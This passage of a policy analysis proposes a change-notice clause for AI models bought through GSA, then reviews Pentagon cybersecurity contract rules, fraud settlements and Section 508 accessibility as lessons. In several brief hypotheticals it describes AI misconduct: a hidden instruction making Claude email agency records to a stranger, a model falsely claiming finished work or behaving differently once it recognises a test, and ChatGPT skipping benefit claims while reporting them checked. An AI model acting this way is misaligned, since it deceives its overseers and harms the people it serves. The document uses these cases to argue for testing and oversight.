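Small changes can also add up. Suppose a model resists 99% of hidden malicious instructions, and each of ten updates lowers that figure by one percentage point. A lab could call each update immaterial, but after all ten the model would resist only 89% and fail 11 times as often. The contract should therefore require each version to be compared with the last one the government tested, not with the previous update.

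Security emergencies need a different rule. If Anthropic discovers that a hidden instruction can make Claude email an agency's records to a stranger, it should fix the fault that night, without waiting 30 days or keeping the faulty version available for 30 more. Paragraph (i) handles this reasonably well because notice can follow the change and a lab only has to make "reasonable" efforts to keep the old model running. A stricter clause would need an explicit exception for emergencies.

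Paragraph (i) does not apply to a stronger model that a lab uses only internally, because the agency's product has not changed. But GSA would have a good case for requiring notice if that model could rewrite Claude for Government's safety filters without a person checking the result.

### A model change-notice clause

In the clause below, "Developer" again means the lab that trained the model. "Service" means the model and anything else the Developer controls that affects the model's behaviour, including system prompts, safety filters and routing rules. "Baseline" means the version that CAISI or the agency last tested. If neither has tested a version, it means the version in use when the order began.

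1. The Developer must notify GSA and CAISI at least 30 days before a planned change that would (a) replace or retire a model; (b) raise the model's score, by more than a margin CAISI has published, on an agreed test of its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons; (c) let the model take a new kind of action, such as sending email; or (d) make errors, bias or unsafe behaviour more common by more than a margin stated in the order. The Developer must measure (b) and (d) against the Baseline.
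2. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, the Developer's tests and any harmful effects. If testing is unfinished, the Developer may send the results later, but before agencies start using the new version.
3. The Developer must run the agreed tests on every new version of the Service. If any employee has good reason to believe that an earlier change should have led to a notice, the Developer must send one within 72 hours.
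4. Before it retires a model, the Developer must let agencies use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days. The period begins when an agency can use both. GSA may agree to a shorter one.
5. The Developer may change or withdraw a model immediately to fix a security flaw or prevent serious harm. It must notify GSA within 72 hours and explain why it could not wait.
6. The agency's logs must show which version of the Service, and which model, produced each answer.
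7. The Developer must notify GSA before it allows an unreleased model to modify or monitor the Service without human review.
8. GSA will tell agencies about a retirement within two business days. It will keep other advance notices confidential until the Developer announces the change.

The Developer sends its notices directly to GSA, as it would incident reports. This answers an objection to the June draft from the Business Software Alliance, which argued that a contractor selling someone else's model can't "flow up" duties to the company that developed it.

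The clause uses numerical margins because companies can keep disputing what counts as "material". The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026) asked GSA to replace the June draft's absolute "material change" standard. A numerical margin would give labs more certainty, but it has to be large enough for a test to detect.

Suppose a model gives a false answer in 1% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a lab would need about 2,300 trials of each version. For a rise to 1.1%, it would need about 163,000 trials of each. GSA could reasonably require notice when the failure rate doubles, but not for every small increase.

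### The cost of waiting

Retirement notice would be the cheapest part of the clause for Anthropic, which already gives its customers more than 30 days' notice. The main expense would be the computing capacity to run two models at once. GSA could also easily defend the retirement notice term under the commercial-products rules, because it resembles what Anthropic offers its other customers.

Notices of other changes could become a burden if the margins were too small. GovWin IQ warned in March that small businesses whose products depend on a frequently updated AI platform might struggle to keep up with GSA's notice requirements. Under the model clause, a small company using Claude in its product would not have to investigate each update, because Anthropic would test it and send the notice. Anthropic would also have to test every revised system prompt, but it could automate most of that work.

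Labs would probably object most strongly to giving notice of a more capable model before its release. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to federal customers on 10 July 2026, so it would have had to notify GSA by 10 June. It might not have finished testing by then, so the clause lets labs send results later. Labs might also worry about leaks, which could help rivals or move a publicly traded lab's share price. GSA should limit access to these notices to a few named officials.

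Hegseth's January AI strategy called for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. FedRAMP's rules also favour speed, since they can let a lab add a model before notifying agencies.

Advance notice doesn't have to slow agencies down if the lab sends it before the public release. If OpenAI waited until release day to give notice, civilian agencies would get the model 30 days later, which is still within the limit Hegseth set for the military. Keeping the old model for another month wouldn't delay the new one, because agencies could use both.

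The 30-day notice period would do some harm if the new model were much safer than the old one, or if an agency urgently needed it to find flaws in its own software. GSA could add a right to waive the period in such cases. GSA should be reluctant to waive it for a model that is suddenly much better at cyberattacks, because agencies may need that month to restrict what the model can reach on their networks.

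## What cybersecurity conditions in contracts achieved

Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required suppliers that hold its sensitive data to meet a standard with 110 security requirements. This rule gave the government a way to punish companies that misstated their security, and the government has collected millions of dollars from them. There is much less evidence that the rule made suppliers secure, or that it changed how they protect anyone else's data.

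For most of that time, companies assessed their own compliance. The Pentagon spent about six years preparing a system of outside assessments, then suspended it four months before it was due to become a general requirement. The same problem would arise if a frontier lab reported its own safety results to GSA, because a contracting officer can't check those results either.

### The clause and the standard

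The condition is in the DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR, as *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It applies to companies that keep sensitive but unclassified defence information, such as the drawings for a missile part, on their own computers.

These companies have to follow SP 800-171, a NIST publication whose 110 requirements range from locking idle screens to scanning for software flaws. A company must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days in case the Pentagon wants to examine them. It must also include the clause in its contracts with subcontractors that handle the same information. Under the Pentagon's rules, an incident report does not by itself show that the company's security was inadequate.

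The clause does not apply to purchases of only off-the-shelf commercial products, so the Pentagon could buy a standard chatbot subscription without it. However, a small machine shop that receives one sensitive drawing has to meet all 110 requirements.

The standard is also out of date. NIST published a third revision in May 2024, but the Pentagon had already issued a deviation that keeps contractors on Revision 2, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Officials at the programme's accreditation body told auditors that they could need up to a year to update training and exams after a change. A contract that named a particular AI test would go out of date much sooner, so it is better to name the tester and let the tester update the test.

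### Working out a score

At first, a company accepted the clause by signing its contract, and it could list the requirements it had not yet met in a plan for meeting them. Since 30 November 2020, the Pentagon has also required companies to score their compliance and post the score in a government database.

The score starts at 110. The company subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters.

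| Unmet requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication | 5 |
| Scanning for software vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Limiting staff to the access they need | 3 |
| Assessing risks periodically | 3 |
| Locking idle screens | 1 |
| Preventing reuse of old passwords | 1 |

The company loses 18 points and scores 110 − 18 = 92. That looks like a good score, but an attacker might be able to get in with just one stolen password. A company that missed 18 one-point requirements would get the same score and might be much harder to attack. The lowest possible score is −203, because the deductions for all the requirements add up to 313.

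The Pentagon's later certification rules partly deal with this weakness. A company that scores at least 88 can get a temporary certificate while it fixes its remaining gaps, but generally only if each gap is worth one point. The aircraft-parts company would fail despite its 92. A score for AI models should include a similar rule, so that a lab can't make up for a model that helps with pathogens by getting good marks for accuracy.

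### What the audits found

In 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. Auditors found weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and known vulnerabilities left unpatched. They chose a small number of companies by judgement rather than at random, so the audit could not show what share of the industry was failing. It did show that companies could sign the clause and still not comply, even when their contracts were worth over $1 million.

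The broader figures come mostly from companies that sell compliance services. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence contractors conducted for one of these companies, CyberSheath, 87% reported scores below 70. CyberSheath stood to gain commercially from publicising bad results, but the contractors had little reason to understate their scores.

More recent surveys suggest that companies' confidence is a poor guide to their compliance. In August 2026, CyberSheath and another vendor, Kiteworks, published reports on contractors' readiness. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) summarised the reports as showing that contractors were becoming more confident about compliance while their ability to prove it lagged.

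### Outside certification and its suspension

Congress responded in the defence authorization act for 2020 by telling the Pentagon to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. The resulting Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to check whether companies were following rules that already applied to them.

CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, companies with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements each year. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements in SP 800-171, and companies with sensitive defence information were to hire an accredited private assessor every three years. At Level 3, for the most critical information, government assessors would check 24 more requirements. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a 36-month rollout starting on 10 November 2025.

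| Phase | Planned start | Main addition | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 2026 | Private assessors at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessors at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | All contracts within the programme's scope | Suspended |

The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and the later milestones on 13 July 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", too few assessors and complicated timetables, which she said were driving small businesses and new entrants away from defence work (MeriTalk). Executives had been warning that the rule was pushing out small suppliers (Stone, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, Reuters, 2026).

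The Pentagon had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The estimate left out the cost of meeting the requirements, because the Pentagon reasoned that companies should have met them already. Many had not, so they faced both costs. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cited an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, over $7 billion.

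The shortage of assessors was predictable. By December 2025 the programme had authorised 92 assessment firms. The Pentagon had estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment every three years. Each firm would therefore have to do roughly 280 a year, or more than one every working day. GAO warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

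The Pentagon's own staff were not ready either. The programme office wanted 70% of the relevant purchasing staff, about 113,000 people, to take an introductory course within a year. By September 2025, 267 had finished it.

Cost is a weaker objection to testing frontier models than to assessing suppliers' cybersecurity. Anthropic can afford an assessment that might ruin a machine shop, and CAISI would have to assess a few labs, not tens of thousands of suppliers. But the shortage of assessors is a serious warning for GSA. If GSA requires a CAISI test before CAISI has enough staff, agencies will either wait for models or get used to waiving the test.

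The suspension also shows how quickly an administration can take a condition out of contracts. Within days, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) required contracting officers to amend active solicitations and to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts before the next option period or in the next scheduled modification. Companies had already paid for certificates that the Pentagon no longer required.

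Davies said in September that the Pentagon was working through more than 1,100 responses from industry, and that more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). She also wanted to rely less on checking a company at a single point in time. In October, Federal News Network obtained an internal summary of the responses that included an option to restart Phase 2 within about 90 days for a narrower group of companies, according to Secureframe's *Where CMMC stands right now* (2026). By mid-November the Pentagon had not released the task force's report or chosen an option.

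Meanwhile, the 110 requirements, the 72-hour reporting rule and self-assessment remain in force, along with some government-led assessments. A senior official at each company must also confirm every year that the company still complies.

### Punishing false statements

A company that lies about its score mainly risks being sued under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against defrauding the government. A company breaks it by knowingly making a false claim for payment, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can still be liable if its executive signs without checking. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

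| Company | Settlement | What the government said was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104 and left it in place after a consultant found the true score was −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Failed to meet security requirements on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts |
| Illumina | $9.8 million | Sold gene-sequencing machines with vulnerable software while claiming that it met security standards |
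| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Failed to meet security requirements on Army, missile-defence and NASA contracts |

MORSECORP is the clearest case because the company admitted the main facts. It posted its score of 104 in January 2021, and its consultant reported a score 246 points lower in July 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

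The other cases depended more on allegations. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors* notes that Illumina's settlement involved no finding of liability. A company may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of fighting it, so these payments do not prove that every allegation was true.

Insiders started several of the cases. A former director of engineering brought the Raytheon case and received about $1.5 million, or 18% of the settlement, according to Alston & Bird. ILC's former director of cybersecurity will get $2.35 million. These insiders knew things that a government auditor might never have found. Safety researchers at a frontier lab would be in a similar position.

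The law can also reach a company that has no contract with the government. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining business, made parts for larger defence contractors and paid $421,234 over poor protection of the drawings. The government alleged that the company had *caused* others to submit false claims (Department of Justice, *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*). If Anthropic gave Carahsoft a false test result and Carahsoft passed it on to GSA, the government could use the same theory against Anthropic. That would partly make up for the lack of a contract between Anthropic and GSA.

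Smaller cases show that the government examines self-assessments. LOGZONE, a logistics company, paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle a case over two Navy contracts. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* (2026) treated the case as a warning to companies that assess themselves. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests the risk may have grown since July, because self-assessment is now the main check.

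Still, the penalties were modest and came late. The four settlements in the table total $35.8 million, about what Anthropic took in every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. Raytheon settled in 2025 over alleged failures that ended in 2021, and a lab might replace a model several times in that span. The law can deter a lab from lying, but it is far too slow to protect an agency from a dangerous model.

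### If a lab attests to a safety test

Suppose GSA required Anthropic to report how often a new version of Claude falsely claims to have finished its work, and Anthropic reported 3 failures in 3,000 trials when its internal records showed 60. An investigator could prove the reported number false as easily as MORSECORP's score could be proved false. If Anthropic had said only that Claude was "reliable", the government would have to argue about what the word meant. A numerical result would also leave officials less room to bring a politically motivated case.

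A useful attestation would name the model version, the test, the number of trials, the result and the date. It should also say which safeguards were switched on. Otherwise, a lab could test a heavily filtered version and let the agency assume the result applied to a version with more freedom to act.

The lab should also have to correct any result it learns is wrong. MORSECORP's worst decision was to leave its old score in place after the consultant's report. A model's result could need correcting within days, for instance if a researcher found that the model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

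The government has to show that a false statement was important to its decision to pay. GSA could make this easier to show by making an accurate report a condition of placing orders, and by acting on bad results. If GSA kept paying a lab that it knew had skipped a test, the lab could argue that the test had never mattered.

Damages of three times the government's losses would hardly matter to a lab that charges a nominal flat fee, although each false claim would add a penalty of thousands of dollars.

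The threat of a fraud case may lead lawyers to tell a lab to run fewer tests, or to describe the results so vaguely that nobody can call them false. GSA can limit this by specifying which tests the lab must run and protecting the lab if it honestly reports a bad score. The Justice Department already gives companies some credit for disclosing violations. Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant Capital Partners, settled for $1.75 million after disclosing their own, and the National Law Review described the settlement as a sign that the department would reward companies that come forward.

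### Secure-software attestations

The government also sought a much broader promise from software producers. In May 2021, after Russian hackers got into federal networks through a compromised update from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered agencies to demand better security from their suppliers. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use software only from producers that had attested to following secure development practices.

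CISA published the standard form in March 2024. A senior executive had to state, among other things, that the company built its software in protected environments, kept track of outside components and checked for vulnerabilities. Agencies were to collect forms for critical software by June and for other covered software by September. A company that could not make one of these statements could submit a plan to fix the problem.

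This requirement covered ordinary commercial software, which the Pentagon's clause mostly does not. A company could also use one form for every agency, much as it could use a single AI safety report. But a company did not have to publish a score or let an assessor in. Much of the form described continuing efforts, so even an honest executive might struggle to say exactly when the company had stopped complying.

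In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stronger system in which companies would send CISA evidence for their attestations and CISA would check some of it. Officials could refer attestations that failed the check to the Justice Department. President Trump removed those plans in June. In January 2026, his budget office withdrew the uniform requirement, arguing that it had put paperwork ahead of real investment in security.

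Agencies may still ask for the form. One agency could now ask a software company for it, another could ask for something different and a third could ask for nothing. A framework contract is supposed to prevent this kind of duplication. There is little public evidence about whether the form made software safer while it was compulsory. The budget office's criticism was plausible, but both it and the earlier claim that attestation would improve security were assertions.

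The Pentagon's cyber clause has lasted longer than the software form, partly because it is in a regulation. The form depended on budget-office memos, and another memo was enough to end it. GSA's AI clause is closer to the software form, since it took effect through a class deviation.

### The government-wide incident rule

Formal rulemaking also has problems. In October 2023, the officials who write the FAR proposed a government-wide rule, FAR Case 2021-017, that would have required contractors to report cyber incidents. It would have covered contracts involving information and communications technology, including off-the-shelf products. Contractors would have had eight hours to report an incident to CISA and would then have sent updates every 72 hours.

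The proposal also addressed a weakness in fraud cases by stating that compliance was material to payment. It would have required contractors to keep lists of the components in their software and to give CISA and the FBI access to affected systems after an incident. Companies objected to the short deadline and the breadth of that access, and many wanted the government to make its reporting rules consistent first.

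The comment period closed in February 2024. No final rule appears to have followed, so the FAR still has no general duty of this kind nearly three years later. Individual programmes do have their own rules, as FedRAMP does for cloud services.

A related proposal, FAR Case 2017-016, has been in progress for even longer. It would extend rules on sensitive government information to civilian contractors, using the newer revision of SP 800-171. Its latest comment period closed in July 2026. Secureframe warns that the rule, if finalised, would apply at once, without CMMC's gradual introduction.

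GSA should therefore not wait for a FAR rule before asking labs to report incidents. It could start with a short contract clause and pursue the formal rule at the same time, so that the reporting requirement has a better chance of surviving a change of administration.

### AI in the defence authorization acts

Congress has begun to apply the cybersecurity approach to AI suppliers. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address threats such as stolen model weights, poisoned training data, tampering and disloyal staff. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing standards, including CMMC, and to bind contractors through the DFARS.

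This gives the Pentagon a firmer legal basis for some AI security terms than GSA has for its clause, because Congress has considered how labs secure their model weights. The section also covers more than the 110 requirements, which protect the government's information but not a company's own model.

But section 1513 is about protecting AI from theft and sabotage, and would not by itself require OpenAI to tell the Pentagon that a model had lied to its users. Another part of the act requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing the models it uses. That could support an evaluation duty, but it assigns the work to the department and does not specify what a lab must hand over.

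Congress asked for a progress report on the security framework by mid-June 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the framework or turned any of it into contract terms. A month after the deadline, the Pentagon suspended most of CMMC, one of the programmes Congress wanted the framework to build on.

The 2027 act was still unfinished in mid-November. The House bill, which had passed by 216 votes to 212, would provide for a briefing on how CMMC affects small businesses. The Senate's version, which had stalled in July, would offer grants of up to $100,000 for Level 2 assessments. Both provisions concern defence suppliers in general, and neither would add a security term for AI labs.

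### Did companies change more than their paperwork?

The Pentagon does not seem sure that its conditions worked. In July, eight and a half years after contractors became obliged to meet the 110 requirements, it asked industry for advice. Its questions included "Do self-assessments improve cybersecurity posture in practice?", according to Holland & Knight (2026). It also asked which controls actually protect sensitive information.

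Answering these questions well would require comparing breaches at defence contractors with breaches at similar companies that had no such duty, before and after 2017. Little public evidence of that kind exists. Counting reported incidents would not be enough, because a reporting duty raises the count even if attacks stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that companies took the rules seriously. In a survey published in October by Redspin, a cybersecurity company, 78.2% of contractors said they either held an outside Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification despite the pause. Three-quarters said Level 2 was worth having for reasons beyond eligibility for contracts, and most said they had not cut their security budgets. However, Redspin works in the certification business, and the results are self-reported rather than based on inspections of contractors' networks.

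The settlements suggest otherwise. Johnson Controls, which supplies heating and cooling systems, paid $5 million in November 2026 to settle allegations covering January 2018 to August 2025. If the allegations were accurate, a large company with several federal customers ignored security terms for more than seven years. A few such cases can't show how common the problem is, because investigators look for companies that may have broken the rules.

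Even full compliance might not help a contractor's other customers. SP 800-171 applies to the systems that hold or protect the government's sensitive information, so a company can move that information to a separate network, secure only that network, and leave its commercial network unchanged. This is often the cheapest sensible choice.

Frontier labs can also limit contract requirements on data handling to their government services. Anthropic, for example, could store agencies' prompts in a special government service without changing how it stores a bank's prompts. But if a contract required testing the underlying model, Anthropic would have to build a separate model to confine the benefits to the government.

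The Illumina case is therefore a better guide than most of these cases to what a safety duty might do. Illumina sold a commercial product, so fixing its software could have protected private laboratories as well as federal ones. The settlement does not prove that any private laboratory became safer. But if GSA wants a contract to improve AI outside government, it should apply the duty to the model that all customers use.

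## What accessibility conditions in contracts achieved

Since 2001, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act has required US agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, unless an exception applies. Because the requirement covers ordinary commercial software, it is a better test than the Pentagon's cyber clause of whether government buying can improve a product for everyone.

The results are poor. In GSA's latest assessment, agencies reported that fewer than half of their most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the accessibility standards. More agencies ask vendors for accessibility than check whether vendors delivered it. Section 508 has done better at spreading a common standard and vendor report format, which universities and state governments now use too.

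### A duty on the buyer

Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986, but it had little force until an amendment in August 1998 let people with disabilities file complaints and sue. The statute, which GSA reproduces in *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended*, requires each agency to give disabled employees and members of the public access to information comparable to the access others have. It exempts national security systems.

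The 1998 amendment also required the Access Board, a small federal agency, to write technical standards, which took effect in 2001. The section on websites had 16 checkpoints, including one that required a text description of every image. In 2017 the Access Board replaced these with standards based on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which the web's main international standards body maintains.

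The statute gives officials six months to write a revised standard into the FAR. This time they took until 2021, according to *VA Needs to Prioritize Accessibility for Individuals with Disabilities* (2025), an audit of purchasing at the Department of Veterans Affairs by its Office of Inspector General.

Section 508 puts its duty on the agency, so a software company does not break this law by selling an inaccessible program, even to an agency. The seller has to make the program accessible only if the agency's contract requires it. Under GSA's AI clause, by contrast, the contractor makes most of the promises, and the agency can decide whether to enforce them.

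### From market research to complaints

Suppose an agency wants to buy an online training system. Section 508 affects the purchase at five points.

1. The agency does market research to find out which products meet all or part of the standards.
2. It asks each vendor for an accessibility conformance report. The vendor fills in a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, or VPAT, saying whether the product supports each requirement. The University of Idaho Library describes the result as a "vendor generated statement".
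3. The agency tests the product, or should. Software can check some requirements automatically, but a person has to check others, such as whether the description of an image makes sense.
4. If no product fully complies, the agency can buy the one that "best meets" the standards. It can also claim an exception if compliance would be an undue burden or would fundamentally alter the product. It then has to give disabled users the information in some other way.
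5. An employee who can't use the system can complain to the agency that bought it, or sue the agency.

Agencies use the "best meets" exception far more than the others. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, eight agencies reported 979 such exceptions in force, compared with 45 for undue burden. About half the agencies had no system for tracking exceptions, and about two-thirds did not keep the required plans for giving people access in another way.

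Only 15 of the 60 agencies in the assessment had received any accessibility complaints in the previous year. They reported 136 in total, of which 81 went to a single agency. The government's websites get over two billion visits a month, so the low total probably has more to do with how few people complain than with how few have trouble.

### How a vendor's report can pass an inaccessible product

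*Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015), a study from a university library, compared vendors' accessibility reports on 17 research databases with automated scans of three pages from each.

Nine of the 17 vendors said they fully complied with the rule on describing images. The scans found problems with images on 14 of the 17 databases, leaving at most three without any, so at least six of the nine vendors had claimed full compliance for a database with image problems. Three-quarters of vendors also said their forms fully complied, but the scans found at least minor problems with the forms on every database.

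For a blind researcher, this could mean a search page with three boxes that lack proper labels. A screen reader, which reads the page aloud, would announce the boxes without saying which one is for the author's name. The vendor would still have reported that the forms complied. One vendor wrote only that its forms "should" work with screen readers, and gave no sign of having tried this.

Even an accurate report can omit the main problem. Many databases deliver articles as PDFs, and an old PDF may be just a picture of a page, which a screen reader can't read. None of the 16 checkpoints clearly covered PDFs, and 12 of the vendors did not mention them. A database could therefore pass every checkpoint even if a blind researcher couldn't read some of its articles.

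The scans contradicted 37 of the 189 claims they could check, or 19.6%. The sample was small and the reports used the 2001 standards, so the rate may differ now. But *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, a more recent study of how librarians use these reports, cites research that still finds them frequently outdated, incomplete or inaccurate. The librarians, accessibility specialists and purchasing staff interviewed for it tended to see the reports as marketing.

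A lab's own safety report could fail in both of these ways. The lab could write that a model "should" refuse to help with cyberattacks when nobody had tested whether it did, or answer every question on GSA's form and leave out a danger the form did not cover.

### What the government found when it looked

The statute requires the Justice Department to report on compliance every two years. The department reported in 2012 and then not again until January 2023, when it published a *Section 508 Report to Congress and the President* (2023) with GSA. In 2024 the department submitted GSA's assessment to meet the requirement instead of writing a separate report.

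In the 2023 report, results differed widely depending on who did the testing. The 24 largest agencies said that 90% of the public web pages they had tested met the standards, or 70% without one agency's automated results. Most of the results probably came from automated tools, which cover only 25–30% of the standards. GSA itself tested the PDFs downloaded most from these agencies and found at least one problem in 74% of them. PDFs are not web pages, so the gap does not prove that agencies exaggerated, but it is a good reason to want an outside check.

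Since 2023, GSA has also had to assess accessibility across the whole government every year. It sends agencies a questionnaire, asks them to test their most-viewed content, and combines the answers into a conformance score from 0 to 5.

| Fiscal year | Respondents | Average conformance score | Most-viewed content that fully met the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 249 agencies and components | 1.79 | Under 30% on average |
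| 2024 | 245 agencies and components | 1.74 | 20% to 34%, depending on type |
| 2025 | 60 agencies for the score; 152 components answered other questions | 1.96 | 37% to 45%, depending on type |

The rise in 2025 may not reflect an improvement. GSA changed the questions and had fewer respondents, and it warns against comparing the percentages with earlier years. Government Executive (2026) reported that 43 agencies did not answer.

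The score is also hard to interpret because it mixes failed tests with missing ones. GSA averages nine categories, such as software and public web pages, and gives a zero where an agency has a product but no results. An agency with perfect results in one category and no results in the other eight would score 5/9, or about 0.6. But an agency can also raise its score by testing only its best pages.

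All the data is self-reported. In the first assessment, several officials said they feared retribution for answering honestly or had been asked to change their answers, according to Government Executive's *Many agencies fail to meet tech accessibility mandates, report finds* (2024). Actual accessibility could therefore be worse than the scores suggest.

The main problem with software is that agencies don't know whether most of it meets accessibility standards. They tested about 5% of their software in 2025, and 47% of what they tested fully complied, so they had confirmed that roughly 2% of it met the standards.

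The purchasing figures are the most useful part of the assessment for anyone drafting an AI clause. In 2025, 48% of agencies said they "almost always" put accessibility requirements into their solicitations, but only 30% almost always checked what the vendor delivered. GSA found no meaningful correlation between how well agencies handled accessibility in purchasing and how accessible their technology was. Agencies that did more testing and repair tended to have more accessible technology. This is only a correlation, and agencies with more money may do better at both, but it fits what auditors found at Veterans Affairs.

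The auditors looked at 30 of the department's most important systems. The contract documents included accessibility language, and some vendors had supplied reports saying their systems complied. Purchasing staff did nothing more to verify compliance. The department's own accessibility office had classed only four of the 30 as compliant. Screen readers could not identify the headlines in one of the others, a training system for staff who process veterans' claims.

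The auditors drew their sample from a database of accessibility defects, so the department's other systems may be more accessible. The interviews may explain why the contract language had so little effect. Of 29 contracting officers, 19 had received no formal training on Section 508 before buying the systems. The senior official responsible for writing the purchasing procedures, who had held her post since 2018, told auditors she did not know she had that duty.

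Some agencies do much better. The Social Security Administration reported that all of its most-viewed technology complied, so the standards can be met.

### Spread beyond federal agencies

Federal buying gave vendors a reason to fill in conformance reports, and other customers then began asking for them. California applies Section 508's requirements to its state agencies. UW Libraries' *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing* explains that the University of Washington scores a vendor's report before buying or renewing a database, tries using the product with only a keyboard, and negotiates accessibility terms into the contract. Some private companies ask their suppliers for the same reports.

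The reports also seem to have become easier to get. Only one of the 17 vendors in DeLancey's study had published its report, and another took nine months to send one. The *VPAT Repository* of CARLI, a group of Illinois academic libraries, now lists reports or accessibility statements from many of the main database vendors.

Section 508 is only partly responsible for this. Public universities have their own duties under disability law, and a Justice Department rule will require many of them to meet a specific web accessibility standard. The first deadline has been extended to April 2027.

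Europe has gone further. In 2014 its standards bodies published EN 301 549, an accessibility standard for public buyers of technology, and the Access Board wrote its 2017 revision to be broadly consistent with it. Vendors can now use one template to report how their products meet both standards. The EU later used EN 301 549 to judge public-sector websites. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has also imposed accessibility duties directly on companies that sell certain consumer products, including smartphones and e-books.

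AI testing could develop similarly. If CAISI's tests worked well in GSA's contracts, states could ask labs for the same results, and Congress would have a tried method to write into law.

### Did mainstream products change?

There are signs that accessibility conditions in federal contracts led companies to improve their products, but little proof. Adobe added support for screen readers to its Acrobat software in 2001, the year the first Section 508 standards took effect. A year later, Macromedia did the same for Flash, then a common format for animated web pages, and advertised that this would help customers comply with Section 508. Both companies sold these products to everyone, so private users benefited too. But disabled customers and their advocates were also pressing for changes, so the companies might have made them without the contract conditions.

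The Acrobat example also shows that adding a feature to a product doesn't ensure that people use it. Acrobat lets authors add tags that identify headings and tables for screen readers. Twenty years later, 73% of the government PDFs that failed GSA's tests had no tags.

Other evidence is less encouraging. GSA's *Executive Summary* reports that in the 2024 assessment, fewer than half of respondents said that common products such as chat systems, video players and survey tools fully complied. For systems that handle staff performance reviews, the figure was 6.9%. Some of these failures may result from how agencies set up the products. But if federal buying had reliably changed the market, agencies should find it easier by now to buy an accessible chat system.

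A good study would compare products that vendors sold to agencies with similar products that they did not sell to agencies, before and after 2001. No one seems to have published one.

### How AI compares

Accessibility has a big advantage over AI safety because its standards can stay the same for years. Whether an image has a text description is a yes-or-no question, and the answer will mean the same thing in five years. The first accessibility standards lasted 16 years, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in about four months. AI safety standards have to change much faster, which is another reason for a contract to name CAISI as the tester rather than specify a particular test.

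Even a stable standard can miss problems that users encounter. DeLancey cites a study in which checking websites against the web guidelines alone would have missed more than two-thirds of the problems that disabled users found. Yet no more than 17% of agencies test any type of technology with disabled people before releasing it. The study supports testing AI services as staff use them, which paragraph (j) of GSA's AI clause allows.

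Under Section 508, each agency is supposed to check each product itself, but most have no staff with time to do it. In 35 of the 60 agencies, the accessibility manager does the job part-time, averaging about nine hours a week. GSA is building a shared library of vendors' reports, which will save some effort but won't make the reports more accurate.

CAISI could avoid this problem by testing each AI model once on behalf of all agencies. If testing were left to individual contracting officers, they would probably accept the vendor's word, as their colleagues at Veterans Affairs did.

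A blind employee knows at once when a screen reader can't read a page, and has a legal right to complain. But a person harmed by an AI failure may never find out about it. If ChatGPT skips 8,000 benefit claims and reports them as checked, the staff will think the job is finished, and applicants will know only that their payments are late. GSA should give staff and the public a simple way to report suspected AI failures. But complaints have done little to enforce Section 508, where failures are much easier to notice, so enforcement has to rely mostly on the lab's duty to report incidents.

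Complaints about inaccessible products go to the agency, and the vendor may face no penalty unless the agency enforces its contract. Only 38% of agencies almost always include a clause that holds the vendor accountable. GSA now recommends that agencies refuse inaccessible products, make vendors fix them at their own expense, and consider past failures when renewing contracts. It also suggests that Congress consider cybersecurity methods, such as requiring approval before an agency uses a system. An AI clause could include all these measures from the start.

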